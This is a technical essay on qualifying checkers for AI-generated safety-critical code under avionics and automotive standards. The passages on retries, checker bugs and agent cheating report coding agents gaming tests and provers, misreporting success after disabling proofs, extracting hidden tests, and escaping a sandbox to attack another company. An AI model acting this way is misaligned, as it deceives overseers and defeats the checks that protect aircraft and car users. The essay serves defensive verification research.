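The checker must also work for every input the generator might receive. Pothon requires evidence that, for any permitted input, the checker will either confirm that the translation is correct or detect the error. If the team's modelling standard permits 60 kinds of block, producing this evidence is a large but finite job. If the prompts are in prose, the team can instead restrict the output, for example by rejecting any code outside the subset of C that the analyser handles.

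FAQ D.7 requires protection as well: one tool must not be able to interfere with the other. This is easy to arrange for a generator that only writes files, but many companies run language models as agents, which can also open files and execute commands. If an engineer asks an agent to get rid of all warnings, it might change the analyser's setting from 16 to 32 bits. It could also suppress warnings by editing only the code, because many analysers ignore a line that carries a special comment. The team can run the analyser on a machine that the agent cannot reach and reject any code that contains such comments.

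Finally, the two tools must not share a cause of error. FAQ D.7 gives two ways to avoid this. Different people can develop the checker in a separate project, though not necessarily in a different organisation, or the checker can use a different technical approach. Pothon rules out common libraries and doubts that two tools written in the same programming language are dissimilar if they depend on the same compiler.

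### What a TQL-5 checker can replace

If the team meets these conditions, the required qualification levels are much lower. In Pothon's main example, an unqualified generator produces the code for the aircraft. A second generator produces another version from the same design, and a checker compares the two versions. The first generator needs no qualification because the other two tools verify its output. The second generator and the checker can miss an error but cannot put one into the aircraft, so as a unit they need only TQL-5. A single generator whose output was not verified would need TQL-1 at Level A.

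TQL-5 applies only if the company claims credit solely for verifying the source code. The company may not use an unqualified generator to justify less testing, so it must still run every test that DO-178C requires for handwritten code. Pothon adds that agreement between the two versions does not by itself satisfy any objective, because both may depart from the requirements.

He reports that companies have used the approach successfully for simple output such as configuration files and databases. Code generated from a design is harder to verify, and he expects that to take a mixture of several tools and manual review. He concludes that the benefits of dissimilar tools are "generally very low". But he was thinking of generators that a company could otherwise have qualified. For a language model, the realistic alternative is a programmer who writes the slip function by hand, and the team would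 have to verify that code against the same six objectives. So any time the model saves on writing is a gain, as long as verification takes no longer.

### The same model under ISO 26262

A language model that writes code for a car would be rated like any other code generator. It could therefore go unqualified, even for ASIL D brake software, if the company can justify a TD1 rating by arguing that reviews, tests and static analysis will reveal the model's errors.

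Without that argument, the model could be classified as TCL3, and the four qualification methods would be of little help. Validation means testing the model against a specification, which raises the TOR problem again. Confidence from use would presumably have to be rebuilt for each new version. Development to a safety standard would require the model's maker to have followed the standard from the beginning.

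A TD1 rating is based partly on the assumption that engineers will read the code carefully. The company makes this assumption when it evaluates its tools, perhaps at the start of the project. If the model then produces three times as much code as the programmers used to, the reviewers may read it less carefully, but nobody has to revise the rating unless someone notices the change.

### Whether human review keeps pace

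He and colleagues followed a medium-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double their output with AI. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

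The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

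On these figures, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that received no human comment roughly quadrupled. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. This seems unlikely to explain most of them, because the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while silent approvals doubled.

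The company's code did not visibly get worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects. For example, an overflow that occurs only during hard braking might not show up in these measures for years.

The company makes customer support software. An avionics company could not leave a third of its Level A code without human review, because DO-178C requires it and an auditor would notice missing records. Cursory reviews are harder to detect, since a checklist looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the function or five minutes. Tan cites research showing that experts as well as beginners become complacent about automation, and that training alone does not prevent it. He also cites an experiment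 in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct. A comment above the low-speed cut-off explaining that slip is unreliable at walking pace could have the same effect on a reviewer.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written changes take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

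Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Of those they asked about changes in their own reviewing, 71 per cent said it had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14 per cent disagreed. This shift may help with a fault like the low-speed cut-off, which concerns intent. Developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

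The same shift can trigger tool qualification without anyone planning it. Suppose the reviewers of the brake software stop looking for overflows because an AI reviewer seems to find them all. The AI reviewer must then be qualified at TQL-5, like any other checker that takes over a review. Adding a second AI reviewer would not avoid this. Pothon argues that unqualified checkers earn no credit, however many are used, if nobody verifies their output.

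### When related models write both the code and the checks

A company that has trouble keeping up may want AI to write the tests and requirements too. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the software company Wind River, gives the examples of generating tests from a description in ordinary language and of working out what existing code is meant to do, then writing requirements for it.

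If the model that wrote the slip function with the unwanted cut-off at 20 km/h also writes the tests, it may well include one at 15 km/h that expects a slip of 0, and the function will pass. If the model also writes the requirement from the code, the requirement will contain the cut-off, and a reviewer who compares the two will find that they agree. All the records will be consistent, but the wheel can still lock on the taxiway. Only someone who checks the function against what the aircraft needs, or against a requirement the model did not write, will notice the fault.

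Using a model from another company to write the tests would be a strong safeguard if the two models made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on more than 350 models. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

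In the smaller collection, pairs agreed on the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed modestly more often, by about 2 percentage points in the smaller collection and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A brake team that picks the two most accurate models on the market may therefore get two that tend to make similar errors.

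To illustrate roughly how much this could matter, suppose one model writes 10,000 functions and misreads the requirement for 200 of them, and another, equally accurate model writes the tests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second model will misread about 4 of those 200 requirements, and perhaps one in the same way as the first. Now suppose some requirements are ambiguous, so that the second model misreads 60 of the 200. If it chooses the same wrong reading as the first in 60 per cent of those cases, 36 faulty functions will pass their tests. The 60 misread requirements are invented, and the agreement rate comes from Kim and colleagues' work on exam questions. They did not study code, so their percentages are not a sound basis for calculating a miss rate for software.

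In another experiment that was closer to checking, they used one model's answers to mark those of the others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, accepting a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. An AI reviewer that works out itself what the slip function should return could fail in the same way.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult questions answered by four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All four got six of the questions wrong, and the models tended to be confident when they shared a wrong answer. The sample was too small for a statistically significant result, and flaws in the questions could explain some of the shared errors.

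These results expose a weakness in FAQ D.7 when both tools are language models. Two models from different companies have separate developers and development projects, so they appear to have the independence the FAQ describes, but they may have been trained on much of the same text, which could act like the shared library that Pothon rules out. A different technical approach is a better safeguard. The static analyser calculates ranges of values and was not trained on other people's code, so there is no reason to expect it to repeat the model's mistake about overflow.

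### What regulators and standards bodies have said

Most current work on AI and safety standards concerns AI inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises runways or pedestrians. Little of it covers products that contain no AI but were written by it, such as a brake function written by a language model.

According to Tan, the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 defines how to develop the machine-learning parts of a system. The joint committee behind it includes EUROCAE's WG-114, whose stated scope is the certification of aeronautical systems that use AI. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles.

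EASA is also writing regulations. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that its first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and a planned second proposal would apply the general rules to each area of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says that the first proposal leaves generative AI, including language models, for a later extension.

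The clearest statement on AI as a development tool comes from a paper in which EASA presented its approach to other aviation authorities. The paper covers AI-based tools used by approved organisations, meaning companies that hold an EASA approval. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the company relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already has essentially the same rule. The word "independently" could matter, because a company might argue that a second language model provides independent verification.

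An applicant who uses a language model to write flight software must still follow the ordinary rules of DO-178C and DO-330. The FAA's recent AI documents address other matters. Its roadmap, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, is about assuring AI in airborne and ground systems. Its March 2025 notice, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services*, governs the agency's own employees and contractors.

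ISO may be the first to publish detailed guidance on AI tools. According to ELISA, its draft standard ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix could eventually give companies more specific guidance than the TI and TD ratings.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Tan makes a good case for judging the artifact rather than its author. A deterministic checker can decide whether a program has a given property no matter who or what wrote it. He tried this approach on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and on the first attempt the program passed all 23 fixed checks required before it could be used. Later in the analysis, some of the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was precise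 enough, so the procedure referred those results to an engineer instead of passing them.

Tan ran this single demonstration himself and does not claim that it shows the structure is safe. It does show how a project can require unqualified AI output to pass a check before it is used. But Tan also points out that even a sound checker will not detect omissions in the formal version of the requirement. When an AI system writes the formal version too, the team needs a separate way to confirm that it matches what the engineers meant.

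Charrier thinks the qualification standard needs an update and that a human has to stay in the loop until then. His reasons are that AI output is probabilistic, that users may not know how the developers trained the system or why it gave a particular answer, and that it may be impossible to estimate how many errors the AI will miss. These are good reasons not to qualify a language model under the present rules. They are less persuasive as objections to verifying its output, since nobody can fully explain how a programmer arrived at a line of code either. DO-330 also does not require an estimate of the miss rate for ordinary checkers.

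Human oversight also depends on what the reviewer can realistically do. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, classify uses of language models by how independently the model acts, how much damage an error could do and how easily people can observe what it produced. They warn engineers against rejecting the models without good reason and against relying on them too much. A reviewer with twice the usual workload is more likely to rely on them too much.

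The existing rules seem adequate for overflows in the slip function. A sound analyser with the right settings will find the fault whether a programmer or a language model wrote the code, and the team can qualify the analyser for that use. The rules are weaker for checking whether the code meets its requirements. They require someone to check the code, but they do not require evidence that this person, or a second AI system, is good at spotting the mistakes that a language model makes. The problem gets worse if the team lets the model keep trying until every check passes.

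## How repeated AI attempts weaken a passing verdict

A language model can rewrite the slip function within seconds each time the analyser rejects it, and an agent can repeat this all night. Programmers also correct their code and rerun the analyser, but they rarely submit fifty versions of one function. Each attempt is another chance for a faulty version to pass.

### Retrying until the tool passes

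Let g be the share of the generator's attempts that are correct, and let m be the tool's miss rate, the share of faulty attempts that it passes. For simplicity, assume the tool passes every correct attempt. An attempt is then correct and passes with probability g, is faulty and passes with probability (1 − g)m, or is faulty and fails with probability r = (1 − g)(1 − m).

If the team allows only one attempt, the probability of admitting a faulty artifact is (1 − g)m. If the generator can keep trying, a faulty artifact gets through on attempt k with probability rᵏ⁻¹(1 − g)m, because the tool must first reject the k − 1 attempts before it. For unlimited independent attempts, these probabilities add up to

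(1 − g)m × (1 + r + r² + …) = (1 − g)m / (1 − r) = (1 − g)m / (g + (1 − g)m)

| Correct attempts (g) | Miss rate (m) | Faulty artifact admitted, one attempt | Faulty artifact admitted, unlimited attempts | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 49.7% | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.9% | 90.8% | 9 |

Retrying makes almost no difference when the generator is right nine times in ten. But when it is right only once in a hundred, half of the artifacts the team accepts are faulty, even though the tool catches 99 per cent of faults. In the last row, the generator has learned what kind of code passes, so the tool's miss rate has risen to 0.1. The average number of attempts needed falls from 50 to nine, and a manager could easily mistake that for progress.

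Retrying increases the number of faulty artifacts that pass, although each passing artifact is as trustworthy as before. Suppose the team needs 1,000 functions and g and m are both 0.01. With one attempt each, the tool passes about 10 correct functions and 10 faulty ones, and programmers have to write the other 980. With unlimited attempts, it passes about 503 correct functions and 497 faulty ones. About half the accepted functions are faulty in both cases, but with unlimited attempts the product contains about fifty times as many faulty functions.

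A real project has both easy and hard functions, and the team may not know which are which. Suppose g is 0.9 for 900 functions and 0.01 for the other 100, with m still at 0.01. On the first attempt the tool passes 813 functions, of which about two are faulty. If the model keeps trying until everything passes, 51 of the 1,000 are faulty. About 90 functions pass only after five or more rejections, and half of those are faulty. If nobody records the number of attempts, these 90 look like the rest.

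A team can also rerun the check on the same artifact. If the analyser sometimes runs out of time and the script treats an incomplete report as a pass, a faulty function will eventually get through without any change to its code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that rerunning an unreliable check until it passes, without recording the attempts, fills the accepted work with artifacts that passed by accident.

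False alarms increase the share of accepted versions that are faulty. If half of the correct versions provoke a false alarm, the g in the denominator becomes 0.5g. With g and m at 0.01, the share rises from about 50 to 66 per cent. Checks written for AI agents can have many defects that cause false alarms. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in one set of checks, of which 24 caused the checks to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model. An agent that has to clear every warning may have to abandon correct code.

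The formula assumes independent attempts, but an agent normally reads the warning before it tries again. Reading the warning helps if the agent understands the fault, because g rises. But if the analyser does not examine arithmetic inside macros, an agent that moves the multiplication around until the warning disappears may put it in a macro, where it still overflows. The more often the agent does this, the higher m becomes.

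Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of retries using two public collections of programming exercises. They used the original unit tests as the checker, then ran more thorough hidden tests to find which passing solutions were correct. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

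The researchers then assigned a benefit to each correct solution and a penalty to each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero when the penalty was larger than the benefit. In brake software, the harm from a wrong solution far exceeds the benefit of a correct one.

The models in that study are old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its wrong passes on three collections of exercises. This link does not prove that tests miss a larger share of a weaker model's faults, because Stroebl and colleagues compared the accuracy each model could reach after passing the tests, and by the formula this falls with g even if m stays the same. They also found that exercises with poor tests accounted for much of the effect, so the figures would probably be better with the much more thorough tests in an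 avionics project.

### What a clean test record says about the miss rate

Passing qualification tests puts an upper limit on m, the share of faults the tool misses, provided the tests contain faults it should report. The chance that the tool catches n such faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/m. After n such tests without a miss, the team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that m is below about 3/n. Tests on correct programs do not count towards n, because they can only reveal false alarms.

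The number of tests needed depends heavily on g. Suppose the team retries without limit and wants no more than 0.1 per cent of the accepted artifacts to be faulty. If g is 0.9, m can be as high as 0.009, and showing that it is no higher takes about 330 tests without a miss. If g is 0.01, m must be about 0.00001, and showing that takes about 300,000.

No qualification described so far comes near that number. Inria wrote about 600 tests for Alt-Ergo. Even if all 600 had contained typical faults, the upper bound on m would still have been about 0.005, and at g = 0.01 up to a third of the accepted artifacts could be faulty. With 30,000 tests, at most about 1 per cent could be.

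The bound also holds only if the tests resemble what the generator produces. Tan requires independent trials and a fixed acceptance rule, and notes that such statistical guarantees apply only to the generator configuration used for calibration. A tool could pass 300,000 tests based on the tool operational requirements (TOR) and still miss most of the overflows that a language model writes after fifty rejections.

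*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows how much the choice of cases matters. It compares flawed and strict versions of three automatic checkers of the kind used to train language models, using cases designed to find weaknesses. The flawed versions passed 56 per cent of the incorrect programs, 83 per cent of the incorrect maths answers and 87 per cent of the incorrect tool commands. The flawed maths checker, for example, accepted a wrong answer if the right number appeared anywhere before it. The strict versions passed none of the incorrect cases.

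These percentages are miss rates for answers that contain the right number and then give a different one, which would be rare in ordinary, honest work. But training that rewards a model whenever the checker passes its answer can teach it to write that way. A miss rate that engineers measured before such training could therefore be far too low afterwards.

### Whether a sound checker avoids the problem

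An obvious objection is that a sound checker has m = 0, so the formula gives zero for any generator that is ever correct, no matter how many attempts it makes. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) proves a formal version of this for a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a program checks each one, always correctly and in finite time. Any candidate the loop accepts has passed the check, even if the model guesses at random.

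The objection is right, and it is the best reason to use sound tools on AI-generated artifacts. But their guarantee covers only the statement they check. For example, running the slip function at 100 km/h and comparing the result with the expected value is a sound check that the function is right for that input, but not for other inputs.

Kang and Kim distinguish verdicts that something exists from verdicts that it doesn't. A single example, such as a proof or an input that makes the slip function overflow, is enough to show that something exists. The claim that no such input exists covers every possible input, so a finite set of passing tests generally cannot settle it. They prove that if no general procedure can decide a type of problem, a loop with a limited number of attempts will wrongly answer "no" in infinitely many cases. A better model finds more faults, but when it finds none, that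 result still can't be trusted in general to mean that none exist.

This matters if the brake team asks an AI system to attack the slip function and accepts the function when the attack fails. The function's two inputs are limited to 16 bits each, so a computer could in principle try every pair. That is impossible for larger programs, so the team needs a proof, such as the ranges a static analyser computes.

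In practice, a faulty artifact can get past a tool that uses a sound method in three ways:

| How the fault gets through | Example in the slip function | What qualification does about it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has a bug | The analyser loses a warning about an overflow | Requires tests against the TOR and, from TQL-4 up, evidence from the developer |
| The team uses the tool outside its assumptions or with the wrong settings | Someone has set up the analyser for a 32-bit processor | Requires the TOR to state the conditions of use, and tests in the project's own environment |
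| The checked property is weaker than the real requirement | The code cannot overflow, but it returns 0 below 20 km/h | Very little: someone must confirm that the TOR cover the check being replaced |

Qualification mainly addresses bugs and wrong settings. Other parts of DO-178C require the team to check that the code meets its requirements, but they do not strengthen a qualified tool's verdict.

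### Bugs in the checker

The best recent evidence about bugs comes from Lean, a proof assistant that mathematicians and AI companies use to check proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a proof verified by Lean is as trustworthy as the kernel's implementation. A soundness bug is a defect that lets someone get the kernel to approve a proof of "False", from which any other statement follows.

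An AI system can get an invalid proof accepted without finding a kernel bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model for writing Lean proofs, wrote for a problem from the 1997 Putnam mathematics competition. The proof had the usual structure of an induction and compiled without errors. But in the main step, several commands failed, and the next one was "apply?", which is meant to suggest how to continue. Because of a bug, that version of Lean treated the step as finished although nothing had proved it. The researchers discovered this by asking Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem.

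According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the bug affected versions before 4.20.0 and let the command report success even when no theorem had passed the normal kernel check. The paper predicts that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that earns them more reward. The Putnam example fits this prediction, but a search that tries many proofs and keeps those that compile would select such a proof even if the model had no information about the bug. The problem's statement may well be true, even though this proof doesn't establish it.

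In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several bugs in Lean's kernel. Lean FRO's release note *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one of them. The bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel and did not affect the setup that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Ramana Kumar found another bug later that month that did affect the recommended setup, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, according to the developers' account, as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix an hour after the bug report. In August, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed fixes for five soundness bugs, including both July bugs.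 Two of the five affected the recommended setup.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, which an OpenAI researcher found with the company's internal models. Nanoda, an independently written checker, caught the exploits of one bug but accepted the false proof that used another. Kumar had also shown that a single proof could exploit both his kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Two independent checkers therefore protect less against a generator that is looking for bugs than against one that makes ordinary mistakes.

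The software around the kernel can also mislead a user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof marked as correct because of a fault in how Lean splits text strings. The company found the fault while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review and stresses that it was not a kernel soundness bug.

These cases apply only partly to certified tools. All three bugs in the September release need deliberately constructed input, so a model that simply retries the slip function is unlikely to trigger one by accident. The people who reported the bugs were also trying to improve Lean. But proof assistants have small kernels so that experts can examine them, while a commercial analyser is usually much larger and its source code is secret. A similar search would probably find bugs in it too.

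Fixing bugs is also slower in a certified project, because each update of a qualified tool may need new evidence. The project may therefore go on using a faulty version for months, even if the AI system that writes the code has information about the bug from a public list.

### Assumptions and settings

Neural network verification provides an early example of a generator built to exploit a checker's assumptions. A verifier tries to prove, for example, that no small change to a photograph will change how the network classifies it. In theory, a complete verifier always either proves this or finds a counterexample. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published a way to build networks that fool a complete verifier.

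*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) traces the weakness to verification methods that typically assume exact real numbers, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for instance, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding drops the 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, or with the operations in a different order, the result is 1. A network's designer can use such a difference as a hidden switch that makes the network behave well in the verifier's arithmetic and badly in the product's.

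The 2020 paper used rounding errors to find images that changed a network's answer despite the verifier's guarantee. It concluded that a verifier that does not model rounding correctly offers no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. A later paper, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), tested several verifiers against the 2021 attack and four new kinds of network with hidden backdoors. Some of the new networks depend on the precision of the arithmetic and others on the order of operations. The paper counts a verifier as sound only if it detects the backdoor every time, even though it is hard to list every order in which a computer might do the additions.

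People designed these networks knowing what they were exploiting, so the results don't show that a language model would do the same by accident. But an analyser set to 32 bits leaves a similar gap when it checks the 16-bit slip function, and a model could write code that passes because of this gap without knowing about it. For results that are too large for 16 bits but not for 32, m is 1. The user's qualification tests should reveal the wrong setting, but they protect the project only while the settings stay the same.

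*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes the closest case to a certified project. Philipp had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that companies use for high-integrity software. A tool called GNATprove then had to prove that the code was free of run-time errors and, for some parts, that it computed the right result. It proved 49,280 statements in all. Philipp supervised the agents but wrote none of their code or proofs.

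While working on one encryption method, the agent could not prove several statements, so it inserted a command that tells GNATprove to assume them and then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using the command but instead switched off proof for parts of the code in many places. Philipp could not forbid this entirely, because GNATprove cannot analyse some code, such as the part that handles network connections.

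GNATprove worked correctly both times under the assumptions it was given, but the agent, as its user, had supplied them. The same could happen with a qualified analyser that accepts such commands. Philipp relied on written instructions and human review, and reports no automatic check for the problem. An avionics team that rejected every such command would also lose the legitimate ones, so someone would have to judge each case.

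Lean has similar options. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* explains that one command expands the software that must be trusted from the kernel to the whole compiler, where known bugs have produced proofs of False. Neither Philipp's agent nor a prover using that option needs unusual skill, because the documentation describes the command.

### Properties weaker than the requirement

Some of Philipp's code had serious faults even though GNATprove had proved every property specified for it. In a program for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the formula that produces the encryption keys. When the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, the two computers appeared to connect normally, but the first encrypted message came out wrong. GNATprove never checked the order of the fields because nobody had specified it as a property to prove.

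In another case, the agent wrote an encoding routine for several sizes of key but always used two bits per number, which is right only for the smallest size. The routine passed every proof and the published test examples for that size. Only the examples for larger keys revealed the fault. Philipp concludes that a person's main duty in such a project is to compare the specification with the standard it is supposed to express.

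*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested this limit by inserting errors into formal models of a game and into statements about them. A Python checking procedure and a Lean-based one both rejected all 12 invalid proof certificates. The Lean procedure also caught three mismatches between the Python and Lean models and flagged six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never occur. But neither procedure detected a rule that described the game wrongly or a theorem about the wrong goal. These errors went undetected because the proofs were valid for the model they were about. The samples are small, but larger ones would not change that reason.

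AI review of the specification may not fix this. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a library of statistical theory that researchers formalised in Lean with AI agents. Three wrong statements survived several rounds of AI review. The agents kept proposing larger changes to the proofs, and the faults were found only when a person constructed counterexamples to the statements. Models also tend to make the same errors as each other, so review by another model is only a partial safeguard.

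Tests are usually much weaker than proofs, and an agent that can run them may build only what they measure. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two commercial coding agents to recreate a web table as a reusable library, using a working table in a different programming framework as the specification. Their 222 hidden tests of the table's behaviour had to run on a demonstration page, because a library does nothing until a program uses it.

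In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests as they worked and see which ones passed, but could not read them. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 12, at least one of the four main functions existed only in the demonstration page, or the library had its own version that the page never used.

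The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, they disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another run that had also scored perfectly, disabling its resizing code made 12 of the 29 tests fail. One agent reported a finished library but had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

The tests were correct, and a proper library would have passed all of them. The instructions asked for reusable parts, and in half of the runs with test access, they also told the agent not to treat the tests as the goal. The study used only one task, and one agent was much worse than the other, so the results can't show how common the behaviour is.

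An avionics project would catch some of these failures. DO-178C requires teams to measure how much of the code their tests execute, which would reveal a library that no test reaches. A reviewer who traced each requirement to its code would notice a requirement that was never implemented.

However, coverage measurements do not show whether tests can detect faults. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks this for tests written by an agent by replacing working functions with broken ones. In one task, it replaced the entire body of an email-processing function with a line that returns 0. GPT-5.4's test ran the function and made three checks, and the broken version passed all of them. A qualified coverage tool would correctly report that the tests execute this function. A team that took that report as evidence that the tests could detect a fault would be relying on something the tool did not measure.

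### Agents that look for a way round the check

An agent may pass a test without doing the task correctly, either because it misunderstands the task or because it finds an easier way to pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one set of tests and kept back another that combines the same features in more realistic ways. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that failing hidden tests is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since an honest solution can also be incomplete.

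*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by giving models programming tasks with no correct solution. Here g = 0, so the formula gives 100 per cent for any miss rate above zero. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. This doesn't contradict SpecBench, because weaker models can have larger gaps just because they write worse code.

Impossible tasks can arise in practice when requirements conflict. If the slip function must never return more than 100 under one requirement but sometimes must under another, no code can satisfy both. A programmer would probably report the conflict, but a model told to continue until every check passes might delete a check or write code that recognises the test inputs.

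Cheating also seems to be most common when a task is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on unseen programming problems in an environment he had secured to keep the answers from leaking. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer. They searched the project's history for the official fix, examined the database behind that history, and then looked through the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where g is low and a higher miss rate therefore weakens a passing verdict the most.

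Gui attributes the behaviour to training in environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, but the attempts don't establish the cause. They also failed, so they don't show how often a well-protected check would pass a wrong answer.

Protecting the check can be difficult. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had tested and validated the environment. The agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and most of the agents had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks and switched off the normal safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of what an agent writing brake software would do. But a company that claims its agent cannot reach the analyser should have better evidence than a record of no past breaches.

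An evaluation by METR (2026), which tests AI models independently of their developers, shows how much a result can depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

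| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the task and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may be quite different on another project.

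Cheating can also affect the results of any tool that reports only whether tests passed, although the time horizon itself has little to do with tool qualification. Such a tool could work exactly as its TOR specify and still count the model's cheating as success. METR found the cheating by examining what the model had done. DO-330 does not require a checker to do that, and the finished code may not show how the model produced it. A sound analyser is less vulnerable to cheating, because knowing the right answer does not remove an overflow. Even an agent that had read the analyser's entire source code would have to find a bug in it, change its settings or add an assumption.

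## Stronger requirements for tools that check AI output

An applicant may do more than DO-330 requires, so a company worried about these weaknesses could add requirements to its own qualification plan without waiting for a new edition of the standard. Six additions are worth considering, and their costs differ a lot.

### Setting the checker's level by the generator

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that when engineers can only weakly assure one component, the system generally needs another to compensate for it. Their example is a guard, a strongly assured program that checks the weak component while the system runs. Their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) calls for checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

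The avionics levels do not follow this principle, since a TQL-5 tool can check code from a generator that would otherwise need TQL-1. A plan could close part of the gap by requiring at least TQL-4 for any checker used instead of qualifying a generator at TQL-1 or TQL-2. The analyser's developer would then have to specify, for instance, how the analyser handles macros and what it does when it runs out of memory.

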